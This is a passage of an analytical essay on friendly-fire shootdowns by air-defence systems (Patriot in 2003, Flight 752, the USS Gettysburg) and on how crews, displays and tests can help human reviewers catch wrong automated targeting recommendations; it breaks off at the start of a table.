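Even a very low error rate would have been dangerous in that airspace. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units, which gave the units millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If there had been two million such observations and the computer had mistaken an aircraft for a missile once in a million, it would have raised two false alarms. Patriot also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so two of its 11 alarms would have been wrong. American Patriot units did in fact engage nine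 ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft.

### The second shootdown

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system holds fire unless an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot. Units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

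On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

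Hawley describes the launch differently. In his account, the officer in charge at the command centre said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare, but they were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley also believes the track came from electromagnetic interference. If so, the track matched no real object, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 nearby.

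In both accounts, the agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because batteries with the same software can make the same mistake. Two independent reports that each multiplied the odds of a missile by 10 would together multiply them by 100, but if the second report was certain to follow the first, the two together would multiply them by only 10.

If Hawley is right about the order, the second look failed because one command meant both "prepare" and "fire". A designer can prevent this by making sure that whatever readies a launcher cannot also release a missile.

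### What changed after 2003

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of combat, because units often have too little time to ask before they must fire at a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop, so nobody found out how much harm the rule would have done. In 2017, Patriot units still needed the Air Force's approval to fire.

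The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry into the Tornado recommended that every aircraft's IFF answer a test query after take-off. He also wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every way the IFF could fail. Both changes address unnoticed equipment failures, which also misled the crew of the Gettysburg in 2024.

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot had operated largely automatically, which heavy missile attacks would require but which suited the 2003 war badly. It called for changes to displays and software to give operators more control. The Army added oversight to the chain of command and began teaching operators how to question the system's classifications. It also tested new software with a larger command post, similar to a warship's combat information center, that was meant to replace a two-person crew in a van in making firing decisions. Hawley reports that friendly-fire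 incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in that test. The unit was badly trained, so the result does not show that the new design failed.

### Flight 752 and a misaligned radar

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. According to the news site Rappler, Iran's air defences were on high alert for an American attack. The German broadcaster DW reports that Iran's civil aviation authority later blamed a chain of errors that began when the unit misaligned its radar by 107 degrees.

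An error like that rotates the whole picture around the unit. An aircraft's altitude and speed still look right, but an airliner that has just left the airport appears to come from somewhere else. The operator lost one of the best clues that it was harmless, at a time when he had reason to expect an attack. The aviation authority found that he could still have recognised an airliner. It also found that he fired without a reply from his coordination centre, and fired again 30 seconds later when he saw the target continuing on its path. The target's steady path was poor evidence of an attack, because an airliner would also continue on its path.

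A Canadian forensic team, in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, judged that Iran's account was incomplete and put most of the blame on the operator. But if Iran is right about the radar, showing the operator more of the unit's own data would not have corrected the direction. He needed a comparison with something outside the unit, such as the known position of the airport or of another aircraft.

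### The West Point experiment

Inquiries cover only the mistakes that reviewers miss, so neither Patriot case shows how often reviewers catch a machine's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues measured that rate in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. The 702 were respondents to a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, limited to those who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

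Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and with some features partly or fully hidden. They gave a first answer, then usually received advice that they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made its advice right or wrong at random. Participants then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it.

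The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those rounds people could see enough to work out the right answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| "Rejected" right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |

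The adjusted figures are about twice as high because they have a different denominator. The first percentages appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. About half of the cadets' 516 rounds should have had wrong advice, and 20 out of 258 is about 8%. The same calculation for the public gives 18%. The adjusted figures cover only the 870 rounds with wrong advice across the two groups, and also allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. They are the better guide to how often people follow wrong advice.

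The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less useful. If the advice was correct in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, 229 rejections would mean they rejected it 89% of the time. But they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice, so most of the 229 must have been cases in which a cadet already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer, so it gives little support to their conclusion that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias.

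The cadets' advantage with wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. The public got only 52% right in practice, about the same as guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude test of skill. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education in AI may have helped, but in their analysis, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

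The experiment also leaves out much of what makes a real review hard. It could not test errors of omission, because everyone received advice before the final decision. It could not show what happens when a machine's label agrees with what the reviewer already expects either, because nobody received a briefing that made an enemy seem more likely. The advice was wrong about half the time, but a system in service should be right far more often, which can make its rare errors harder to catch. The two groups took part three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time.

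### Whether time pressure makes people follow advice

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found some evidence among 28 pathology experts that hurried reviewers rely on the machine. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first on their own and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They did half of the images under time pressure.

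The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but about 7% of the time its wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct assessment. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the AI, and their errors were larger when they followed it.

Researchers often measure such reliance as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

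An expert who first says 30%, hears 70% from the AI and settles on 50% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. That can be sensible if the advice is independent and about as good as the expert's own judgment. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did, and more so under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on it less.

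This is hard to apply to a decision to fire, which has no halfway point. A stronger pull toward the machine's recommendation might change no decisions, or it might tip a reviewer who was already close to firing.

Other experiments have found that time pressure can affect reliance on automation in either direction. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rice and others in 2008, in which it increased reliance, and by Rieger and Manzey in 2022, in which it reduced reliance. The difference may depend on how much effort it takes to use the advice. Following a recommendation that is already on the screen is quicker than checking the data, but ignoring one may be quicker if the reviewer has to stop what he is doing to read it. The West Point results do not settle this, since Kahn and colleagues do not report whether people relied on advice more with 7 seconds than with 10. They describe their study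 as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so designers have very little military research to use.

### What each design choice costs

As before, the table uses assumed reading times. The officer takes two seconds to read a verdict and four to read an altitude plot, so they have spent six seconds before reading any of these additions.

| Choice | Added time | Error it invites |
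|---|---|---|
| Advice appears first | None | Reading the data to fit the label |
| Human enters a reading first | 2 s, plus 4 s to look again after a disagreement | Sticking to a wrong first reading |
| Confidence hidden | None | Trusting weak and strong advice equally |
| Confidence shown | 2 s | Skipping the check when confidence is high |
| Reasons hidden | None | Accepting advice without seeing that it rests on little |
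| Two reasons shown | 4 s | Counting the machine's evidence again as confirmation |
| Fires unless stopped | None | Shooting because nobody objected in time |
| Holds unless approved | 2 s | Letting an attack through because nobody approved in time |

An officer needs 16 seconds to enter a reading, then look at the machine's confidence and two reasons, and then give the approval the shot requires. That is short enough for the subsonic missile in the earlier example, which allows 37 seconds, but too long for the supersonic one, which allows 15. Without the confidence and the reasons, the process takes ten seconds, which leaves time for one more look at the plot.

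#### Who goes first

One reason to have officers look at the data first is that a label can change how they read the data, as false messages did in the shooting experiment by Johnson and colleagues. This support is indirect, because neither the West Point experiment nor the pathologist experiment compared seeing the data first with seeing the recommendation first. The West Point cadets always answered before they saw the advice, and they still followed it in about 8% of the rounds in which it was wrong.

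People who answer first may defend their answer, and answering first doesn't remove an expectation the officer brought from a briefing. Both problems should be smaller if the system asks for a reading, such as "climbing", "level" or "descending", rather than a verdict of "hostile". A reading is easier to give up, and the computer can immediately compare it with the radar data. On the Vincennes, an operator who entered "descending" would have got a warning that the track was climbing. None of these experiments tested such a check, but it would take none of the officer's time unless he and the radar disagreed.

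#### Whether to show confidence

The West Point cadets changed their answers more often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%). The study's summary table gives a higher overall rate, 14%, so the difference is more reliable than the exact levels. The comparable members of the public changed their answers about equally often with either description.

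Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. But both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong, so the cadets were responding to a description unrelated to accuracy. A confidence rating on a weapon could mislead officers in the same way if it came from tests on different targets. The most useful rating would give the system's record against the kind of target under review in similar conditions. Even that rating could be unreliable in a situation the designers had not foreseen. Hawley describes Patriot's algorithms as "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous cases.

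#### Whether to show reasons

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best way to reduce automation bias is to get people to verify the machine's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

In the Tornado case, a list of the computer's reasons would have shown the crew that the track had a flight profile matching the label and no IFF reply. Both were true, and both would have made the wrong label more convincing. Naming the likeliest harmless explanation would have been more useful, such as "also fits a friendly aircraft landing at Ali Al Salem with a failed IFF". From that one line, the crew would have known what to ask the neighbouring battery.

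#### What happens if nobody answers

The system's default takes effect when the reviewer freezes or runs out of time. Under the earlier formula for the firing threshold, the default should be to fire only if unchecked recommendations are right often enough to justify the wrong shots.

American Patriot units were right in nine of their 11 engagements in 2003, or 82%. That is well above the 5% threshold for a two-seat jet when an attack would kill 37 people, and below the 89% threshold for an airliner with 290 on board. The units were right in nine of the ten engagements against supposed ballistic missiles, but wrong in the only one against a supposed anti-radiation missile. Eleven engagements are too few to set a policy by, but they suggest choosing a default for each kind of target instead of one for the whole system.

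A reviewer who can abort a missile in flight, as Patriot operators can, has a few more seconds under either default. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in charge at the command centre because he did not abort the missile before it hit the F/A-18. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and it would be unwise to rely on a reviewer to change his mind within seconds about a threat he has just accepted.

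The equipment also has to enforce a default of holding fire. The operator who shot down Flight 752 was supposed to get approval first, but the launcher could fire without it. A lock that only headquarters could release would have stopped him. However, the same lock on the Patriot battery in Kuwait, which had a poor radio link, would have left it unable to defend itself against a real missile.

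## How to train and organise the crew

Even with a good display and a safe default, a reviewer can misjudge a track when the equipment behind the display has failed. Someone else then has to notice the mistake and speak up in time. On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, nobody stopped the cruiser USS Gettysburg from firing at two American jets. The Navy's investigators found that watchstanders across its strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

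### The night of the shootdown

The cruiser Gettysburg was the air defence commander for the USS Harry S. Truman carrier strike group, so its captain coordinated the ships and aircraft protecting the carrier. The cruiser had reached the Red Sea on 18 December, four days after the rest of the group. A USNI News article describes the hours before the shootdown, and 위종민 (2025) reposted it on a Korean forum in *2024년 12월 ~ 2025년 5월 해리.S.트루먼 항모전단에서 발생한 각종 사고 조사결과*.

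The group planned six sorties by jets to defend its ships during its first strikes on Yemen. The Houthis responded almost as soon as the strike aircraft had left, earlier than the planners expected, and the strike commander sent jets returning from Yemen to join the defence. In four hours, 11 aircraft flew 14 defensive sorties. Air Force Times reports that the Gettysburg's captain called his superiors to voice concern and told investigators that the change had surprised him.

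The threat was real, as the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

The table gives local times, on the assumption that the times in Air Force Times are Zulu (Universal Time), which is three hours behind. Other accounts put the first shot between just before 2 a.m. and about 3 a.m.

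| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8 p.m. | The carrier launches its strikes |
| 9 p.m. to just after midnight | The data link between ships and aircraft is down |
| 1:40 a.m. | The Gettysburg reports no hostile tracks in the area |
| 1:40 to 2:20 a.m. | Defending jets receive conflicting orders and stay in the air, then head for the carrier |
| 2:25 to 2:26 a.m. | The Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two jets |
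| 2:25 a.m. | A military lawyer on the group's staff sees friendly symbols on a supposed missile; a voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
| Until almost 2:30 a.m. | The battle watch captain gives no order to stop |

Not everyone received the order to return to the carrier in a form they understood. As the jets came back, different people had just taken over two key positions in the Gettysburg's combat information center. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. The E-2D Hawkeye watching the airspace around the group had a radar malfunction, and its crew had passed the job to a destroyer.

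Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Two jets then appeared on the screens as "unknown". The captain ordered a missile fired at each without checking their identity by other means.

The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile hit. The second jet's crew used their afterburners to get away, and a missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. Accounts differ on why it missed. The Associated Press's *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reports that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact, while the aircrew told investigators that they saw its motor burn out. Both could be true, but a late correction may have saved two people if the ship did abort the missile, whereas the crew were lucky if it only ran out of energy.

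The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire. Knowing what stopped that engagement would be very useful to anyone designing crew procedures, because it was the only one of the three errors that ended before launch. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* describes the public report on the shootdown as the most heavily redacted of the four the Navy released on the same day.

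### What expectation explains

The investigators' phrase "expectation and false belief" referred to the crew's belief that the IFF and Link 16 equipment was working properly. Aircraft automatically send their position and identity to ships over the Link 16 data link, so a working link would have marked the returning jets as friendly.

A false belief of this kind can mislead people who read their screens perfectly. Suppose an officer knows that jets are on their way home and puts the odds at 4 to 1 that a new contact is a jet rather than a missile. If working IFF gets a reply from 98% of friendly jets and never from a missile, silence is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a jet, and it raises the probability of a missile from 20% to 93%. If the IFF displays half of the replies it should, the same silence raises the probability to only 33%, and if it displays none, the probability stays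 at 20%.

An officer who also expects a Link 16 report, and treats its absence as a second, equally strong sign, would raise his estimate to 99.8%. With both systems broken, he has learned nothing, and his estimate should still be 20%.

Taking silence as evidence of a missile was expectancy bias only for people who had reason to doubt the equipment. For weeks, watchstanders had seen IFF fail intermittently and the link drop out. Anyone who remembered those faults and still relied on silence gave it too much weight. The watchstanders who had just come on duty did not know that IFF was failing, so they reasoned sensibly from a false premise. Training them to think more critically might have led them to ask about the equipment, but telling them about the fault would have been simpler.

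The belief that every friendly aircraft had landed was a separate error, and perhaps a more dangerous one. Before checking the IFF, an officer who believes it might put the odds that a new contact is a missile at 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Knowing that the IFF was broken would not help him much, so he also needs a correct count of the aircraft still in the air.

There was also evidence that the jets were friendly, which the crew did not use. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the investigators as finding "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets. If watchstanders saw those data and dismissed them because they expected missiles, that would be expectancy bias in the full sense, but they may never have seen the data.

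Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* offers some candidates. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote it before the investigation came out and relied on unnamed sources, so his details need caution. He says one operator on the Gettysburg received a valid encrypted IFF reply from the jet before the ship cut its radar coverage for the helicopter. When the radar picked the jet up again, somebody misidentified it as an incoming missile. He also says another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the computer.

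The next table separates the causes. The last column is a judgment about whether the problem would have remained for a crew with no particular expectation.

| Cause | Effect | Without the expectation? |
|---|---|---|
| IFF and Link 16 faults | Friendly jets appear as "unknown" | Same problem |
| Less radar coverage, and the Hawkeye's radar fault | Gaps in the record of where a track came from | Same problem |
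| Handover that left out the IFF fault | New watchstanders trust the silence | They might have asked about the equipment |
| Belief that all friendly aircraft had landed | Any new contact seems hostile | Much weaker case for firing |
| An attack earlier that night | A missile seems likely | Weaker case for firing |
| Little joint training or planning | Crew do not know how or when jets will return | Same gap, but more reason to ask the carrier |

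The crew had such poor expectations because they had trained so little. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It had served as air defence commander for about 43% of the deployment's first three months. A shortage of supply ships cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days. The group's chief of staff said they never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

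The Gettysburg's crew did not take part in planning the strikes. According to The Aviationist, watchstanders did not understand the timing, the plan for aircraft to leave and return, or how the enemy might respond. A crew that has rehearsed the return of strike aircraft expects jets to appear from a certain direction at a certain time. Training can therefore replace a harmful expectation with an accurate one, which is easier than asking people to have no expectations.

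The Navy's public summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser and too little cohesion across the group. The list does not include equipment, and The Aviationist even writes that no mechanical failures contributed. That is hard to accept, because the same article describes a failed IFF system and a failed radar. Associated Press and Breaking Defense both report that investigators also faulted sailors for relying too much on technology. That criticism is fair to sailors who had watched the technology fail for weeks, but much less fair to those who came on duty without being told of the failures.

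### Reporting faults to the people who rely on the sensor

The strike group's leaders did not hear about many of the equipment failures before the first strikes. Eyer adds that the Gettysburg did not report the loss of its cooperative engagement system, a network that combines radar data from several ships and might have identified the jet independently. He also believes that the Navy delivered the ship's software without telling the crew about known faults that delayed IFF, Link 16 and electronic-warfare messages.

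A fault log is little use here if only technicians read it, because the watchstander judging a track needs to know how the fault affects the evidence. "No reply does not mean hostile" is therefore a more useful warning than "IFF degraded", and it is best placed next to the track's label. A track marked "unknown: no IFF reply, IFF unreliable tonight" would still be unknown, but the label would no longer look like a finding against the aircraft. The handover between watches should include the same warning, and the person taking over should repeat it back.

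Crews can also test the equipment by querying an aircraft they know is friendly. The Gettysburg's own helicopter was landing at about that time. If the crew had queried it and seen no reply, everyone would have known that a missing reply from another aircraft meant little. One successful test would not have proved that the system worked, because the fault came and went. If the system missed half of all replies, one test would have a 50% chance of revealing the fault, and four separate tests would have a 94% chance.

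A ship can have so many minor faults that crews stop listening to warnings about them, which is a reason to limit the handover to faults that change how somebody should read a track. An IFF failure always qualifies, partly because it can also disable a safeguard. Eyer writes that the Gettysburg's missile system automatically queries a target before firing and will not fire if it gets a valid friendly reply. If so, a broken receiver would allow the system to fire at a friendly aircraft, because it would not receive the aircraft's reply.

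The rule for firing makes this worse. Eyer writes that ships under attack had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". That rule protects the carrier when the sensors work, but makes every friendly aircraft a target when they fail. A known IFF failure should therefore automatically change the rule, for example by requiring a voice check with the carrier before the crew fires at any contact on a return route.

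### A named person to argue that the track is friendly

"Forceful backup" is the Navy's term for stepping in firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake. The investigators found that watchstanders failed to provide it "as expected, trained on, and certified". Since the crew already had this training and certification, further general encouragement to speak up seems unlikely to be enough.

A single warning may not be enough. Eyer writes that someone on the carrier announced on the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not persistently or forcefully enough for others to take notice. On the Vincennes, an officer stood up and told the captain that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain only raised a hand. In the first TADMUS simulator sessions, about one error in seven was a failure to act on a teammate's message.

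A commander could instead assign one person to argue, before each shot, that the target is friendly, and forbid the captain to fire until he has heard the argument. That person would always answer the same question, "If this is one of ours, what must have gone wrong?" On the Gettysburg, that person could have answered that IFF and the link had failed and that the count of returned aircraft was wrong, all of which was true. A captain who heard these together might have noticed that he could check the count by asking the carrier.

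The fixed question lets a junior sailor speak up as part of his job, without having to contradict the captain. He does not have to believe that the jet is friendly or claim to know better than anyone else.

The designated dissenter should also be free to choose what to ask, since Tolcott's intelligence analysts paid more attention to contrary evidence when they could choose their own questions. But their task was slower than identifying a track, and their results do not show that a dissenter would prevent wrong shots at sea.

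If the person assigned to argue that a contact is friendly is wrong 50 times in a row, the crew will stop listening, and that person may stop trying. It may help to rotate the job between watches and to require the speaker to name one specific check that could settle the matter. A captain can act on "ask the carrier how many jets are still up" more easily than on "it could be friendly".

If the statement takes five seconds and a voice check with the carrier takes 15, the crew has 17 seconds for everything else out of the 37 calculated earlier for a subsonic missile appearing over the horizon. For the supersonic missile in the same calculation, the crew has at most 15 seconds in total, so they would have to make the case that a contact is friendly beforehand, by agreeing where and when returning aircraft will appear.

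### An independent second reading

Two people looking at the same screen can be misled by the same fault, so their readings are not independent. Suppose each reader gets 10% of tracks wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of tracks. But if a fault in the shared display misleads both of them on 8% of tracks, and their own mistakes account for the rest of their errors, both will be wrong on about 8%, and the second reader will remove only about a fifth of the errors.

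A second person at the same console on the Gettysburg would have had the same problem, because the screen showed the jets as unknown. The Patriot batteries that agreed about a nonexistent missile in 2003 had the same weakness. Adelman's experiments with two-person Patriot teams suggest that two people who get the same information in the same order may also make the same mistake.

A second reading should come from another sensor and, if possible, from someone who has not heard the first answer. In 1988, a nearby ship, USS Sides, read a track correctly while the firing ship got it wrong. Three destroyers were operating near the Truman in December 2024 and would have been useful for a second reading, but they were not fully independent. The software fault affecting IFF was not limited to cruisers, so another Aegis ship could have shown the same wrong "unknown".

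The carrier was a better source because the people there who were bringing the jets in to land were expecting them. Asking "Do you have aircraft on approach from the south?" would test the missile label without relying on IFF. Asking "Can you confirm an inbound missile?" would be worse, because it tells the listener what the first reader concluded.

The captain also needs a default for when nobody answers the request within, say, ten seconds, either to treat the track as unconfirmed or to go ahead. Waiting indefinitely would defeat the purpose of air defence, and taking silence as agreement would repeat the crew's error with IFF.

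### A cease-fire word that anyone may use

The strike group operated under what the Navy calls command by negation. According to Eyer, subordinate commanders act on their own authority while the admiral or his battle watch captain watches, and either can overrule them. The admiral therefore had a timed veto over each of the Gettysburg's shots, since the ship would fire unless someone senior objected in time.

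No senior officer stopped the second shot. Task & Purpose reports that the investigators concluded the admiral should have. The first person on his staff to see a problem was the lawyer, who noticed the friendly symbols at about the time of the first launch. The second missile followed within about a minute, so the lawyer had very little time to persuade someone else to act.

Relaying the warning uses up that time. Suppose each person needs ten seconds to hear a warning, understand it and pass it on. A warning that goes from the lawyer to the battle watch captain, then to the cruiser's captain and then to the weapons operator takes 30 seconds. If the lawyer warns the operator directly on the open circuit, it takes ten. Neither route would have saved the first jet if the lawyer noticed only after launch, but the shorter one would have given the second jet a much better chance.

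The word used to stop an engagement has to mean only one thing. In 2003, an order to bring Patriot launchers to "ready" may have caused a missile to be launched by mistake. A naval crew can already intervene with "break engage", "hold fire" or "cease fire". Having several commands is useful for an expert, but there may be too many for a shocked staff officer. According to Air Force Times, the Navy also has a codeword for possible friendly fire, "bittersweet". A commander could decide that this word alone will stop further launches at the named track and abort any missile the ship can still control.

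If anyone can use the word, people will sometimes stop a shot at a real missile. Imagine 100 engagements, two of them against friendly two-seat jets. If the word stops 80% of the wrong shots, it prevents 1.6 of them and saves about three lives, assuming each hit would have killed both crew members. If it also interrupts 5% of the 98 correct shots, it delays about five. If each attack that gets through kills 37 people, as the attack on the Stark did, letting anyone use the word causes more deaths than it prevents once more than about one delay in 57 lets an attack succeed.

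These numbers are invented, but they support limiting the stop to one track and to the time needed for a check, perhaps ten seconds. After that, the captain can order the shot again and give a reason aloud. The stop should be easiest to use when the threat is least urgent. At 2:25 the Gettysburg had reported no hostile tracks for 45 minutes, which gave the staff a reason to question a new contact, though it did not prove the contact was harmless. Business Insider describes some confusion about whether the attack was over.

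The rule will work only if people are not punished for using it wrongly. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* reports that, after the shootdown, a Navy official said consequences for those involved could include losing a watch qualification and having to earn it again. It is reasonable to make a watchstander who missed a fault requalify, but doing the same to someone who called a cease-fire in honest error would teach the rest of the crew to stay silent.

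### Rehearsal with misleading intelligence

To learn these procedures, crews need not only briefings but also exercises in which something they believe turns out to be false. An officer who has practised only with accurate intelligence and working sensors has never had to abandon an expectation.

An exercise based on the Gettysburg case could begin with an attack. The instructors then announce that all aircraft are back, change the watch and disable the IFF without telling the new crew. Two returning jets then appear. In a second version, the contacts look the same at first, but one is a missile. Without it, crews might pass by holding fire every time, which would prepare them to repeat the Stark's mistake.

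The mix of friendly and hostile contacts in training also affects what crews learn to expect. If half of the late contacts in training are friendly, crews may expect the same ratio in a war where nearly all are hostile or nearly all are friendly. Instructors should vary the mix and tell crews afterwards how often each type occurred. The delayed shots in Taylor's police experiment suggest that a reassuring expectation can be as harmful as an alarming one.

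Rehearsal also gives crews the feedback they often lack after real encounters. An instructor can show them when each person first had the evidence, who received it and what happened to it. For the Gettysburg, the debrief would have focused on a correct identification that one person may have had while the captain was ordering the shot.

The evidence that training reduces bias is promising but indirect. A short briefing on biases helped Tolcott's analysts, but they did not have to act within seconds, and an effect that lasts for an afternoon may not last through a long deployment. The investigators noted that fatigue may have affected the Gettysburg's crew, so at least some rehearsals should take place at 2 a.m., after hours of simulated attacks, with the same people who would be on watch.

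Joint exercises matter more than extra drills on one ship. A cruiser's crew practising alone can learn to question a label, but cannot find out whether the carrier's staff will answer. If a group has lost training time, its commander can also have a different ship run air defence. The destroyer USS Stout had acted as air defence commander while the Gettysburg was away. Keeping the Stout in that role for the first night of strikes would have given the Gettysburg time to catch up, though cruisers are better equipped for the work and the Gettysburg would still have had to take over eventually.

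### What the Navy changed

The Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults by December 2025. The War Zone reports that the Navy also began 15 training initiatives, led by the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is responsible for ensuring that future training includes lessons from accidents. The admiral who oversaw the investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of units and commands.

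The software repairs address the most concrete cause, and they should help even crews that never hear of the Gettysburg. The Navy still needs fault reporting, because software will fail again in ways nobody has found yet. A senior official told Breaking Defense that he could not say with full confidence that the Navy had dealt with everything that could happen.

The training changes are harder to judge, because a count of initiatives does not show whether crews now rehearse with failed sensors and false intelligence, or whether they make fewer mistakes when they do. Some of the causes were also outside training centres' control. A shortage of supply ships cut the group's exercise, and the Navy had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea when it released the report.

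Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, accepted part of the blame. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and proficiency, and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude". This suggests that commanders can act on the combined risk before anyone sees an ambiguous track. Broken IFF, a poor data link and a crew new to the group might each be acceptable alone, but when all three occur together, the commander can delay the strike, change who controls the air defence or require a voice check before firing.

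### The losses of 2026

American forces have lost more aircraft to friendly fire since the report came out. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters in March 2026, early in the war with Iran. Toropin (2026) mentions the losses in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* but gives no cause. They may have involved a mistaken expectation, failed IFF, poor coordination between US and Kuwaiti forces or something else, and we can't tell which from the shootdowns alone.

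On 4 December 2026, an American aircraft brought down a US Air Force F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. In a preliminary assessment quoted in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026), US Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting" and said the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats. A full investigation is under way.

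The recent threats make it reasonable to investigate expectation, as they did on the Gettysburg, but they are not evidence that it caused the error. The phrase "incorrect targeting" does not identify the cause either. The Pentagon announced on 6 December that it would use the term in place of "friendly fire" for any engagement of American or allied forces by their own side, so it covers both a pilot who mistook the F-16 for a drone and one who aimed at a real drone and hit the wrong aircraft.

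## How to test whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

The most direct way to measure how often reviewers would stop the system from firing on the wrong aircraft is to slip wrong recommendations into an exercise and count how many the crew refuse. The number of training courses a navy has added does not measure this.

### Setting up the exercise

The test belongs in a simulator, or on a ship in port with its launchers locked, because a fake "hostile" label on a real aircraft could get people killed. Airports don't face this risk when they add a fake gun to the X-ray image of a real bag. It also makes sense to test an ordinary crew, just as the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells testers to assess training on representative users, not on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews.

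Test staff then have to choose which errors to plant. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) lists ways an AI's output can fail, and several are easy to apply to air defence. The system might label a climbing airliner hostile, switch a label back and forth after tiny changes in the data, or report high confidence based on a poor radar return. Some of the errors should be recommendations to hold fire against a real missile, because otherwise a crew could pass by refusing every shot.

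Reviewers also need a fair chance of catching the error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between evidence of a problem being available in time and the person noticing it. Before the exercise, a few experts should therefore look for each planted error with no time limit, using only information the ship's crew could see or ask for. If the experts cannot find an error, the fault lies with the sensors or the display. The results should still include those errors, under a separate heading, because the ship would still fire on the aircraft.

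The exercise also varies the briefing and the time limit. Half of the crews hear that an attack is likely, and half hear that the area is calm. The time limits could be 15 and 37 seconds, as in the earlier missile example. Each track should appear in every combination, with different crews, so that one easy track does not make a condition look safe.

For every recommendation, the test staff record whether the officer accepted, refused or delayed, and how long he took. They must count delays separately because a delay prevents the shot if the ship can't fire without his approval, but not if he only has a veto.

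### Why the briefing has to vary

If every crew expects an attack and the system wrongly recommends firing on an airliner, we can't tell from an officer's acceptance alone which bias led to it. He may have followed the machine (automation bias) or mistaken the airliner for the attacker he expected (expectancy bias).

The invented figures below show how to separate the two. They give the share of harmless tracks that crews would fire on.

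| | No recommendation | Wrong recommendation to fire |
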